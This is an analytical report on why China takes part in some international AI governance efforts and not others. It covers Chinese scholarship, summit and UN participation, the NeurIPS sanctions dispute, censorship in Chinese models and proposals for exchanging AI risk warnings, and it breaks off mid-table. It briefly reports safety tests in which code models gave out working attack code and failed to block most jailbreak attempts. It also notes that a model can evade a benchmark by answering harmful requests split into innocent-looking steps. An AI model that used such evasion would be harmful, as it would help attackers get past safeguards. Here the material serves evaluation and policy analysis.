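# Barriers to China's participation in international AI governance and the remedies Chinese analysts propose

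## Who writes about China's place in AI governance, and which bodies China has joined

International AI governance consists of the treaties, standards, declarations, institutions and exchanges through which states and others try to guide AI across borders. Most of it is recent and non-binding. Governments agreed on the first general principles in 2019, and new initiatives multiplied after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. China has joined some of these efforts but not others, even though only the United States clearly rivals it in AI research and industry.

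Many Chinese analysts have written about why China has so little say in international AI rules when it has so much technology. They often refer to discourse power (*huayuquan*), the ability to set the terms, agenda and norms of an international debate and to win support for one's own proposals. They count China as part of the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, and often treat China's difficulties as one example of how these countries are excluded.

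The word *anquan* in these texts is hard to translate because it means both "safety" (preventing accidents and harm) and "security" (protection against threats). Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, a study from the Netherlands, note that when Xi Jinping applies the word to AI, he means both national security and the proper working of the technology. A Chinese call for cooperation on AI *anquan* can therefore concern crime or foreign pressure as well as tests of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

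### The writers and their ties to the state

Much of the writing comes from universities, especially Tsinghua in Beijing and Fudan in Shanghai, which both answer to the Ministry of Education. Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, has also chaired the expert committee that issued China's AI governance principles in 2019. Other authors work in state research bodies, such as the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a foreign-policy think tank under the city government, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Legal scholars also write on the subject, and some at the China University of Political Science and Law and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have published their own drafts of a national AI law.

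Companies also write about China's place in AI governance, sometimes jointly with universities. Two Alibaba Group employees and two Tsinghua researchers drafted *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach"), a paper from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the Alibaba Group that circulated for comment around mid-2024. It praises Alibaba's models in a boxed passage and warns governments against regulating risks that have not yet arrived. That position is respectable, but one would also expect it from Alibaba because the company sells models.

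The group of writers is small, and the same names recur. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is first author of the *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an index of national readiness. A national science programme and the Beijing city government helped fund it. Zeng and a Cambridge academic also co-led *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a government-run annual meeting. The report's contributors include foreign professors and staff of CAICT, Tencent and the *People's Daily* website. Zeng and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan both sat on the United Nations advisory body whose figures Chinese authors now quote.

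These ties do not make the scholars spokesmen. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe Chinese AI policymaking as highly contested among many actors. They also summarise what the scholars want from other countries: a part in writing common norms, more sharing of information, joint management of cross-border risks, and cooperation in law enforcement, including mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another for evidence or other help in a criminal case. The scholars name two obstacles, "stigmatisation" by the West and an acute sense of rivalry between countries. Many conclude that China should look for partners in the Global South instead.

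### The countermeasure article

Chinese analysts often publish such views as countermeasure (*duice*) articles, which list problems and then give the state matching recommendations. A good example is Han, Zhou and Xu (2025), *人工智能全球治理的现状、困境和中国路径* ("Global Governance of AI: Current State, Dilemmas and China's Path"), which follows the order of its title. Han Yonghui is deputy head of an institute for international strategy at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies. The article opens with a decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee, as such articles normally do.

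The authors find four faults in global governance:

- Developing countries are largely missing from the talks. They lack technology, money and trained people, and the United States restricts the spread of AI, partly by acting against Chinese companies.
- Institutions do not coordinate. UNESCO deals with ethics and the World Intellectual Property Organization with intellectual property, but no UN agency covers the whole field. Meanwhile the United States and the EU use export controls and limits on the movement of specialists to turn rules into weapons.
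- Technical standards (agreed specifications or methods, usually voluntary) come from several bodies at once, among them the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the UN's telecommunication agency (ITU). These bodies share no definition of fairness, safety or transparency.
- Commitments outrun results, because most principles bind nobody. Japan's are the example.

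Under the last heading, the paper presents IBM's decision to stop supplying technology for mass surveillance as regrettable because it held back facial recognition in public security, which the paper counts as a benefit that poor governance failed to deliver. The paper also states that 176 countries use AI surveillance, but the index it cites, by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, examined 176 countries and found such systems in 75. Countermeasure articles rely heavily on second-hand figures, which are worth checking against the original sources.

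The paper proposes four remedies. First, China should press international bodies to give developing countries more votes, host regular forums, set up a fund for poorer countries, and use the worldwide excitement about AI to complete its own regulation. Second, it should help write safety and ethics standards and bring in ideas from Chinese philosophy, such as the unity of benevolence and wisdom. Third, it should sign agreements on cross-border data flows and classify data by sensitivity, with separate approval procedures for each class. Fourth, it should push governments and international organisations to set timetables for keeping their promises, with outside supervision. These remedies only loosely match the four problems the paper identifies. The long passage on data flows addresses none of them directly, and the paper offers little beyond a call for more dialogue to deal with "weaponised"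 rules.

The article hardly criticizes China. Its account of problems mentions the country only twice, as the target of American pressure and as the owner of a Data Security Law that contrasts with America's fragmented privacy rules. Chinese shortcomings appear only in the remedies. Han and colleagues want Beijing to develop its regulatory framework faster, study how developed countries govern AI, strengthen core technology and improve the training of specialists, which implies that China falls short in these areas. This literature is most useful when read this way, because the recommendations show where informed people think the gaps are. They seldom show how large a gap is or whose fault it is. Han and colleagues, for example, name no ministry that should act.

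How much such authors deliberately leave out is harder to establish. The journal requires accepted manuscripts to comply with the national Regulations on the Administration of Publications, which forbid content that harms the honour and interests of the nation. National, provincial and city funds paid for the research, and Han holds a talent award from the Party's Central Organization Department. These are strong reasons for tact, but they do not prove that he and his co-authors suppressed anything. Economists who study global supply chains may sincerely believe that the trouble lies abroad. Still, articles of this kind mention no failed negotiation or mistaken decision by the leadership, and that is very weak evidence that there was none.

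Chinese papers on AI governance are more candid about some subjects than others. The Tsinghua and Alibaba paper said in 2024 that China trailed the United States in top talent, basic algorithms, foundation models, training data and computing power. It cited a lecture to the standing committee of China's legislature, which presumably made this easier to say. It was more careful about administration, recommending better coordination between the authorities "within a country" and a "single window" for dealings with foreign partners, without naming China.

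### The official line, 2023 to 2025

The scholars' writing centers on a short series of government texts, which supply much of its vocabulary. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. It calls for equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules for all countries in developing and governing AI, and for a stronger voice for developing countries. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' technological development, and supports discussions within the UN about an international institution for AI.

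The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance followed on 4 July 2024, at the World AI Conference. Its five parts cover development, safety, the governance system, society, and well-being. It gives the UN the role of "main channel", China's official phrase for the central place it wants the organisation to have. China uses the phrase to argue against small-group forums, which are limited to selected states. The G7 is the usual example.

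In July 2025, again in Shanghai, the government issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Unlike the earlier texts, which state principles, the plan sets out tasks in thirteen points. These cover areas such as standards, computing infrastructure, risk testing, sharing information about threats, and capacity building (training, infrastructure and advice that help other countries develop and govern AI). China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference, and states signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

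The three texts have almost the same priorities. All of them give development at least as much weight as safety and contain the complaint about exclusion, but the later ones are more detailed. By 2025, official documents had come to include many of the measures that countermeasure articles recommend, so a scholar who now calls for information sharing or capacity building may be proposing a new policy or repeating an adopted one.

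### What China has joined

China's record in AI governance forums is more mixed than talk of exclusion suggests, and at the UN it is an insider. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building that had more than 140 co-sponsors. A few months earlier, China had co-sponsored the American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.

China signed the declarations at the first and third AI summits but not at the second. At the first, in Britain in November 2023, it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes as a political commitment to identify shared safety risks together. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU backed the leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation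 on AI Safety Science* (2024), and 27 countries and the EU backed the ministers' statement the next day. China signed neither, though the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that it took part in person and joined the safety discussions. The Beijing start-up Zhipu AI signed the companies' safety commitments at the same summit. China signed again at the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes in its history of British AI policy.

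China also remained involved in the scientific side of the process after the Seoul summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists China among the more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated members of its advisory panel.

The table sorts the main texts by China's position. "Stayed out" means that China could have signed or applied but did not, or that its name is missing from a text that was not limited to a fixed membership. The term is not a judgment about who was to blame.

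| Forum or text | Date | China | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | Joined | UNESCO's member states adopted it together |
| UN resolution 78/265, safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Joined | The United States proposed it, China co-sponsored |
| UN resolution 78/311, capacity building | July 2024 | Joined | China proposed it |
| UN resolution 79/325, scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Joined | Adopted by consensus |
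| G20 AI Principles | 2019 | Joined | China is a G20 member |
| BRICS and Shanghai Cooperation Organization statements on AI | 2025 | Joined | China is a member of both |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Joined | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul leaders' texts | 21 May 2024 | Stayed out | Ten countries and the EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Stayed out | China attended |
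| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Joined | Third summit in the series |
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | Stayed out | China is not a member, but non-members may adhere |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | 2023 | Not eligible to draft | Outside supporters may join; China has not |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened 2024 | Not eligible to sign at opening | China took no part in drafting; later entry needs an invitation |

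At the first two summits on responsible military AI, China backed the 2023 Call to Action but not the 2024 Blueprint for Action. It also did not attend the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. These institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. China's counterpart is a network of institutions that it presents abroad as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

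China is fully ineligible less often than one might expect. Three of the Western-led texts in the table are open to outsiders, although they can join the Council of Europe convention only by invitation. China may not have been welcome to join the other two, and signing the OECD's principles would fit poorly with its insistence on working through the UN.

### Two counts of participation

Chinese authors rarely go through the forums one by one. They quote totals, and two of these dominate.

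The older count comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The Body counted how many of seven non-UN initiatives each of the 193 UN members had endorsed in its own name, not through membership of the EU or the African Union. The seven were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (a club of mostly Western governments), a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Seven countries were in all seven initiatives and 118 were in none. The 118 include 48 of the 54 African states and none of the 29 in the Western group.

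China's score is not in the published chart but can be worked out from the list. China endorsed the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration but none of the other five, so it scores two out of seven, as do 22 other countries. Thirty-one countries scored higher and 139 scored lower. The figure that Han and colleagues and the World Internet Conference use to show exclusion therefore does not apply to China. The Advisory Body's remark about "uneven representation even of leading AI nations" fits China much better.

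The design of the count partly determined its result. One of the seven items is a statement by G7 ministers, so no more than seven countries could have taken part in all of them. Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, written about a draft of the report, calls the case for a governance deficit thin and says it was natural for the G7 to move first because AI had advanced furthest there. That argument is weak for Canada or Italy and cannot justify leaving out China. The Advisory Body answered a related objection, that several of these texts are open to newcomers, by saying that such openness may not bring in enough countries fast enough.

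Some scholars from outside both camps would not treat China as representative of the countries excluded from AI governance. To people in Nigeria or Kenya, China can look like one of the rule-makers. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, group China with the United States as home to the companies that control critical AI infrastructure, and call it a "notable exception" to the concentration of AI resources in the West. By their figures, China holds almost 70 per cent of the world's AI patents.

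The second count comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which covers 40 countries. For governments, it counts five items: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the two military texts of 2023 and 2024, and the first meeting of the safety institutes' network. Six countries (the United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore) have all five. The World Internet Conference reports that these six signed five declarations and initiatives, but the fifth item is a meeting. China has two, the Bletchley Declaration and the 2023 military text, and eleven countries have more.

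The counts of two of seven and two of five understate China's participation. Both exclude UN texts, where China has participated most, and both end in 2024, before China signed in Paris.

Chinese authors less often quote the index's column on non-governmental participation. It lists five items: a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the companies' commitments in Seoul, and three rounds of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists. China is credited with all five, and only the United States and Canada match it. The measure is generous, since participation by a handful of well-known professors and a single company is enough for all five. But those people took part on several occasions when their government did not sign.

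## Exclusion by other governments and mutual distrust

Chinese analysts most often blame exclusion by other governments for their own government's absence from many AI texts. Liang (2025), in *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, wrote that AI governance talks had become "closed, exclusive affairs" that shut out many countries and eroded the trust needed for a global consensus. Liang Zheng, a colleague of Xue Lan at Tsinghua, published the article in *China Daily*, a state newspaper, a few days before the Paris summit.

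Chinese analysts also object to American export controls on chips and sanctions on companies. These are not AI governance measures, but the analysts argue that they destroy the working contacts that lead to agreements.

### How restrictions cost influence

Scholars at Fudan University have developed this argument in some detail. Cai (2025), in *Global AI Governance*, describes a system with many layers and centres, in which the United States, the EU and China are diverging on principles, legal tools and goals. Like Han and colleagues, she sees developing countries at a disadvantage in writing the rules. In *Empowering AI governance*, a newspaper article from the same year, Cai Cuihong argued that AI is changing the distribution of power, so governing it is no longer only a matter of technical regulation.

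Cai is deputy director of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. A team from the same centre published a longer report for the World AI Conference in July 2026, so the two works are not independent. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026) argues that Washington has moved from competing with China in the market to containing it through alliances. Washington restricts advanced chips and works with allies to reorganise supply chains and joint research, which leads to a partial "de-Chinafication" of technology networks.

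Together with Liang's complaint, this gives a chain of steps from a restriction to a loss of influence:

1. Members of a small-group forum draft a text. Outsiders can sometimes endorse it later, but by then they cannot change the wording.
2. Export controls leave Chinese laboratories short of advanced chips. The shortage affects safety evaluation as well as training, as Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, point out, so these laboratories have less to contribute on testing.
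3. Sanctions lists make foreign organisations wary of Chinese partners, including some with whom they could legally work.
4. With fewer joint projects, researchers and officials on the two sides share fewer methods and know fewer of their counterparts.
5. Each bloc promotes its own tests and risk categories in third countries, which find it costly to switch once they have built on one bloc's technology.

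ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported in August that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps. The draft is not yet policy, but it shows that some American officials want countries to choose between them.

The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. Yao and colleagues cite a forecast by the market researcher IDC that about 70 per cent of multinational companies will need separate AI systems for different jurisdictions by 2028. That forecast concerns the cost of complying with different rules and is weak evidence about joint research. Chinese researchers also continue to publish at the main international conferences. At ICLR 2026, Chinese institutions made up about 40 per cent of author affiliations on poster papers and 30 per cent on the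 much more selective oral papers, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026).

The Fudan report's own account suggests that China is less of a bystander than the complaint implies. Yao and colleagues write that China and the United States both try to draw third countries into their own ecosystems by turning their domestic evaluation and compliance systems into international ones. They acknowledge that corporate lobbying led the American administration to relax its limits on one class of advanced chips, and that by March 2026 the best American models were only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones.

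As a remedy, Chinese analysts propose an open network of cooperation in place of rules written by a few countries. Governments would look for common ground on development and draw clear red lines on security. Shared benchmarks and incident reporting would be a politically easier place to start.

### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026, a US sanctions list closed the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a major academic AI conference, to some Chinese researchers for four days, at least formally. NeurIPS makes no rules for governments, but it publishes research on how to evaluate AI systems, and governments' testing institutes hold meetings alongside conferences of this kind. Chinese researchers are very important to NeurIPS. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* reported that Tsinghua was the top author affiliation on the 5,290 papers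 the conference accepted in 2025.

The organisers released their handbook for authors on 23 March. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026), the new policy barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions and affected who could review and edit papers. The handbook linked to the Treasury sanctions office's search tool, which covers several lists of very different severity. Americans generally may not do business with anyone on the strictest, the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, while another list only stops them from investing in certain Chinese companies. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) noted that the tool's database included dozens of Chinese entities, among them large telecommunications firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and that the ban appeared to extend to their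 collaborators.

The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, *Guangming Daily* reported. It said it would remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals if the organisers did not promptly correct their mistake. The threat was serious because Chinese universities use that list to judge researchers' work.

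Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for scientific societies, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference. Its *Statement* (2026) redirected the money to domestic conferences and to international ones that respect the rights of Chinese scholars. CAST also decided that NeurIPS 2026 papers would not count as representative achievements in applications for its own projects, though it would still accept their academic influence if a Chinese national society had assessed them fairly. This decision was narrower than The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) suggested in reporting that CAST would no longer recognise the papers. Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) reports that CAST accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony"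 into academic exchange.

The organisers backed down later the same day, Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, explaining that the link covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow and blaming a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers. The organisers replaced the link and clarified that only institutions on the strictest list were ineligible, which they described as the same policy that NeurIPS and other international conferences had followed before. The sanctions themselves did not change, and the foundation must still obey them because it operates under US jurisdiction.

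The episode supports the Chinese argument about sanctions lists in one important respect, because it shows how the lists can do damage beyond their legal reach. By the organisers' account, no official ordered the wider ban. A private body applied the lists more strictly than the law required. Something similar happened in 2019, when the engineering publisher IEEE restricted Huawei researchers, then lifted the restrictions after protests.

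The speed of the reversal also shows how much influence Chinese researchers have in this setting. It is hard to say how much the boycott contributed, because researchers elsewhere objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, had announced on 26 March that she would not review for the conference. But the organisers receive so many papers from China that they had good reason to listen. Their 2026 committee includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. CAST's funding decision mainly affected Chinese scholars who wanted to attend and, unlike the federation's threat, did not depend on what the organisers did next.

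Some weeks later, 16 Chinese science organisations issued a joint initiative on global AI governance. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* reports that the Chinese Association for AI helped draft it and the China Science and Technology Policy Research Association organised the release. The initiative calls for an open, fair, inclusive and effective system that balances development with protection against risks. It also opposes "technological hegemony, academic barriers, exclusive 'small circles'" and unreasonable monopolies, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted by the trade website CoinGeek. The organisations offer to supply evidence for rule-making, take part in standards work and train people, citing the neutral, cross-border character of scientific societies. Foreign readers may doubt that neutrality because the groups are affiliated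 with CAST, which had just used conference funding to apply pressure. But their complaint about academic barriers was fair, as NeurIPS had conceded in its apology.

### Standing in the network of safety institutes

Neither China nor CnAISDA belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members adopted that name around the time of a meeting in San Diego, when Britain also became coordinator, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same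 ten founded the network in November 2024. Individual Chinese experts did join some sessions at the founding meeting, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*.

In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators of AI models. It covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep adequate logs. No Chinese institute took part as a member in writing it. If governments or companies elsewhere adopt these methods, Chinese developers may have to satisfy them too, an outcome Chinese analysts warn about.

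It is less clear whether the members deliberately kept China out. China had no obvious body to send in November 2024, because CnAISDA started only in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad. It does not test models, although some of its members do. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but the exact relationship is uncertain. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and suggests that the government had not yet settled its approach.

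CnAISDA's loose structure cannot fully explain why it is outside the network. Singer and colleagues note that Canada and France also built their institutes by combining existing institutions. Both belong to the network, but India, which did the same, does not, so China is not the only latecomer outside it. Still, a foreign government that wanted to admit CnAISDA would first need to know whether CnAISDA could make commitments for the Chinese state. In an article by Zhao, Tsinghua's AI governance institute calls CnAISDA a platform for "dialogue and cooperation" with safety institutions worldwide, which leaves that question open.

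### Censorship, state control and distillation

Critics outside China argue instead that the Chinese government's own use and control of AI gives other countries reason to keep their distance. Wang (2026) makes this case in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank.

Wang begins with censorship. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. To comply, developers must keep politically sensitive material out of training data and filter their models' output. Wang cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which Chinese models refused to answer, gave evasive answers or repeated official positions when asked about subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan.

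These controls can still affect a model's answers when it is used abroad. The China Media Project, a research group, found that a Ugandan chatbot adapted from Alibaba's Qwen-3 repeated Beijing's preferred views of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Some companies that deployed a DeepSeek model abroad tried to remove its political bias, not always successfully, while others did not try.

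Wang argues that China's diplomatic proposals put state sovereignty first, give non-governmental groups little role and promise little protection for individuals. The 2025 Action Plan mentions personal privacy but not freedom of expression or access to information. China has endorsed international statements against bias and in favour of cultural diversity while using data-driven systems to police minorities at home.

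The evidence about the models is fairly strong, since several groups independently reached similar results. Wang's account of China's record in negotiations is less convincing. Wang presents the Council of Europe convention as one that China declined to sign, but China was not eligible to sign when it opened. Wang also mentions the declaration on military AI that China rejected in Spain in early 2026, which the United States rejected too.

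Chinese officials and scholars respond mainly with arguments about power. Wang quotes a Chinese consul general who accused some Western countries of using technological monopolies to build a "moat". In a position paper for a UN meeting in July 2026, the government said that every country has the right to choose its own path of technological development. Yao and colleagues add that principles such as "human-centeredness" mean different things in different cultures, and that today's leading models work far better in English than in most other languages. The point about language is a good one, but none of these responses addresses the Ugandan chatbot, which limited what people outside China could learn about their own government.

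Another dispute is over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used large numbers of fraudulent accounts to distil its models on an "industrial scale". Three US security agencies made a similar charge against six Chinese companies in September, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

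In talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although Anthropic and OpenAI restrict its use for building competing models, but this defence does not address the alleged fraud. An American official told Reuters that Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, an American company that suspects Chinese rivals of copying its models is unlikely to give Chinese testers close access to them.

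### Why China signed at Bletchley and not elsewhere

If exclusion explains China's absences, China can be expected to sign texts when hosts invite it and to be absent when they do not. If the critics are right, it can be expected to avoid texts that mention human rights, even when invited.

The Bletchley summit supports the Chinese account. Britain invited China, and China signed a declaration that refers to the protection of human rights. China had also accepted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which gives human rights a central place. Singer and colleagues found that the presence of prominent Chinese figures at Bletchley helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, and that a group of well-connected experts then created CnAISDA. This is good evidence that access leads to further cooperation.

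Seoul is harder to explain as exclusion, because China attended and still did not support the ministers' statement. Exclusion also doesn't explain why China has not backed the 2024 blueprint on military AI or the OECD's principles, both of which it could have endorsed. A dislike of rights language might explain those two cases, but it does not fit the Seoul statement well, which was mainly about safety, innovation and inclusion.

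How much a text demands may matter more than either account suggests. Signatories at Bletchley agreed to identify risks together. In Seoul, ministers went further and planned work on shared thresholds for severe risks. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. It adds that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own companies through international agreements. None of the texts required such inspections, so concern about verification can only be part of the explanation, but it would help explain why China is comfortable with broad declarations and more hesitant as work becomes specific. The OECD principles don't fit this pattern because they are broad and voluntary, and China's preference for the UN probably explains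 that case better.

Rivalry explains Washington's more recent exclusions of China better than human rights concerns do. Chatham House describes Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on technology supply chains, as a coalition based on shared economic and security interests rather than democratic values. A better human rights record would not by itself get China into such a group. Rivalry and China's late start could each explain its absence from the network of safety institutes, and the two explanations are hard to separate while membership stays at the original ten. Offering CnAISDA observer status would help distinguish them. If China declined, or could not decide who should attend, exclusion would no longer fully explain its absence.

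## Sharing information on AI risks and incidents

China can exchange warnings about dangerous AI systems with other countries without belonging to the network of safety institutes. For a warning to be useful, a developer must find a dangerous capability or failure and report it at home, an authority must approve its release abroad, a foreign counterpart must receive it, and someone must act on it.

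The information may concern a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit), an incident (something that has already gone wrong), or a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous, such as help a beginner write malware. China has detailed rules on reporting vulnerabilities and incidents, but they were written with ordinary computer networks in mind and mostly don't cover dangerous test results.

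### What Chinese analysts propose

The most complete Chinese plan is in the World Internet Conference report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, which Zeng Yi led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They propose a monitoring network, within the UN or a similar framework, through which developers and governments would disclose what their most capable models can do and what has gone wrong with them. Countries would regularly run joint tests and publish the results, build a shared set of testing tools, and agree on how to classify risks by type and severity. Experts would discuss routine risks, and national leaders would take up critical ones. In extreme cases, states would jointly suspend dangerous research, halt a model's deployment or restrict funding.

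Zeng and colleagues take much of this from older institutions, including the World Health Organization's system for reporting epidemics and the scale that nuclear authorities use to grade accidents. They also draw on the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted months after the Chernobyl disaster. But an AI convention would depend much more on each government's willingness to report. Instruments in neighbouring countries can detect a radioactive release, so a government gains little by hiding one, while a failure inside an AI laboratory may leave no trace abroad.

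The report's political weight is uncertain. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, organises the conference and may take notice of the report, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. But the official summaries of the main sessions in November 2025 did not address AI safety, and the newsletter concluded that experts rather than top leaders were driving discussion of it.

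That had changed somewhat by July 2026, when Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World AI Conference to safety and called for early-warning and emergency response systems. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites the speech as a sign that the two governments' concerns are converging. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, and proposes something smaller than the UN network:

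- Relevant agencies in China and the United States would each name an emergency contact point for AI. The contacts could later grow into a formal crisis channel, which would also carry notices of vulnerabilities.
- A joint technical group would meet regularly to compare testing methods, ways of classifying risks and rules for reporting incidents.
- The two sides would draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and name the kinds of critical infrastructure they want to protect.

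Xiao also criticizes the Chinese government for repeatedly asking for technical talks free of politics without publishing a clear agenda of its own. As a result, Xiao writes, the United States has shaped many of the proposed items. Writing in English for readers abroad may have made this criticism easier.

### Finding the problem

Chinese testers find dangerous capabilities in AI models and publish the results. In November 2025, CAICT published the results of safety tests on 15 open-source models that write code. The developers were DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, which had by then renamed itself Z.ai. According to AI Safety in China, non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of advanced attempts to get around their safeguards. CAICT rated two of the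 models high risk and nine medium risk.

A bigger difficulty is that laboratories cannot warn others about capabilities they do not test for. CAICT's safety report noted that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. The report gave loss of control over advanced AI a medium-to-low priority, judging the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse.

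Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, measured this difference more systematically. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports companies publish with new models. Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each addressed. They then graded how closely the two countries agreed on each topic.

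| Agreement | Risks | Governance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Bias; weak cybersecurity; dangerous capabilities; models that fail in unusual conditions or that nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; registration; watermarking |
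| Weak | Privacy | Disclosure of information; risk assessments; liability; limits on data and computing power; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree more on which risks matter than on who should disclose them to whom (bottom row). This disagreement is an obstacle to exchanging warnings.

Both sides wanted standardised tests before and after a model's release, but the content of the tests differed. American documents called for tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The nearest Chinese equivalent was an earlier CAICT benchmark that treated hazardous chemicals as a form of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. That benchmark checks whether a model produces forbidden text, not whether the model makes a weapon easier to build than it would be without AI. A model could pass it and fail an American test, for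 instance by refusing a blunt request for a recipe but helping with a series of innocent-looking laboratory questions.

The study is a good guide to what the two governments had written by early 2024 but a weaker guide to the present, because much of its American evidence comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. The samples also differ in kind, since the Chinese one includes 13 company documents and the American one three. Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure how consistently their readers sorted the passages, although two of them graded each overlap independently. Some of the agreement on security risks has probably survived the change of president. Xiao reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order and a memorandum on AI security that again emphasise cyberattacks, malicious use and the evaluation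 of frontier models.

### Reporting it at home

When a Chinese company finds a problem, what it must report depends on how the law classifies the problem. The main duties come from the 2021 rules on security vulnerabilities in network products, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, and the national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
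|---|---|---|---|
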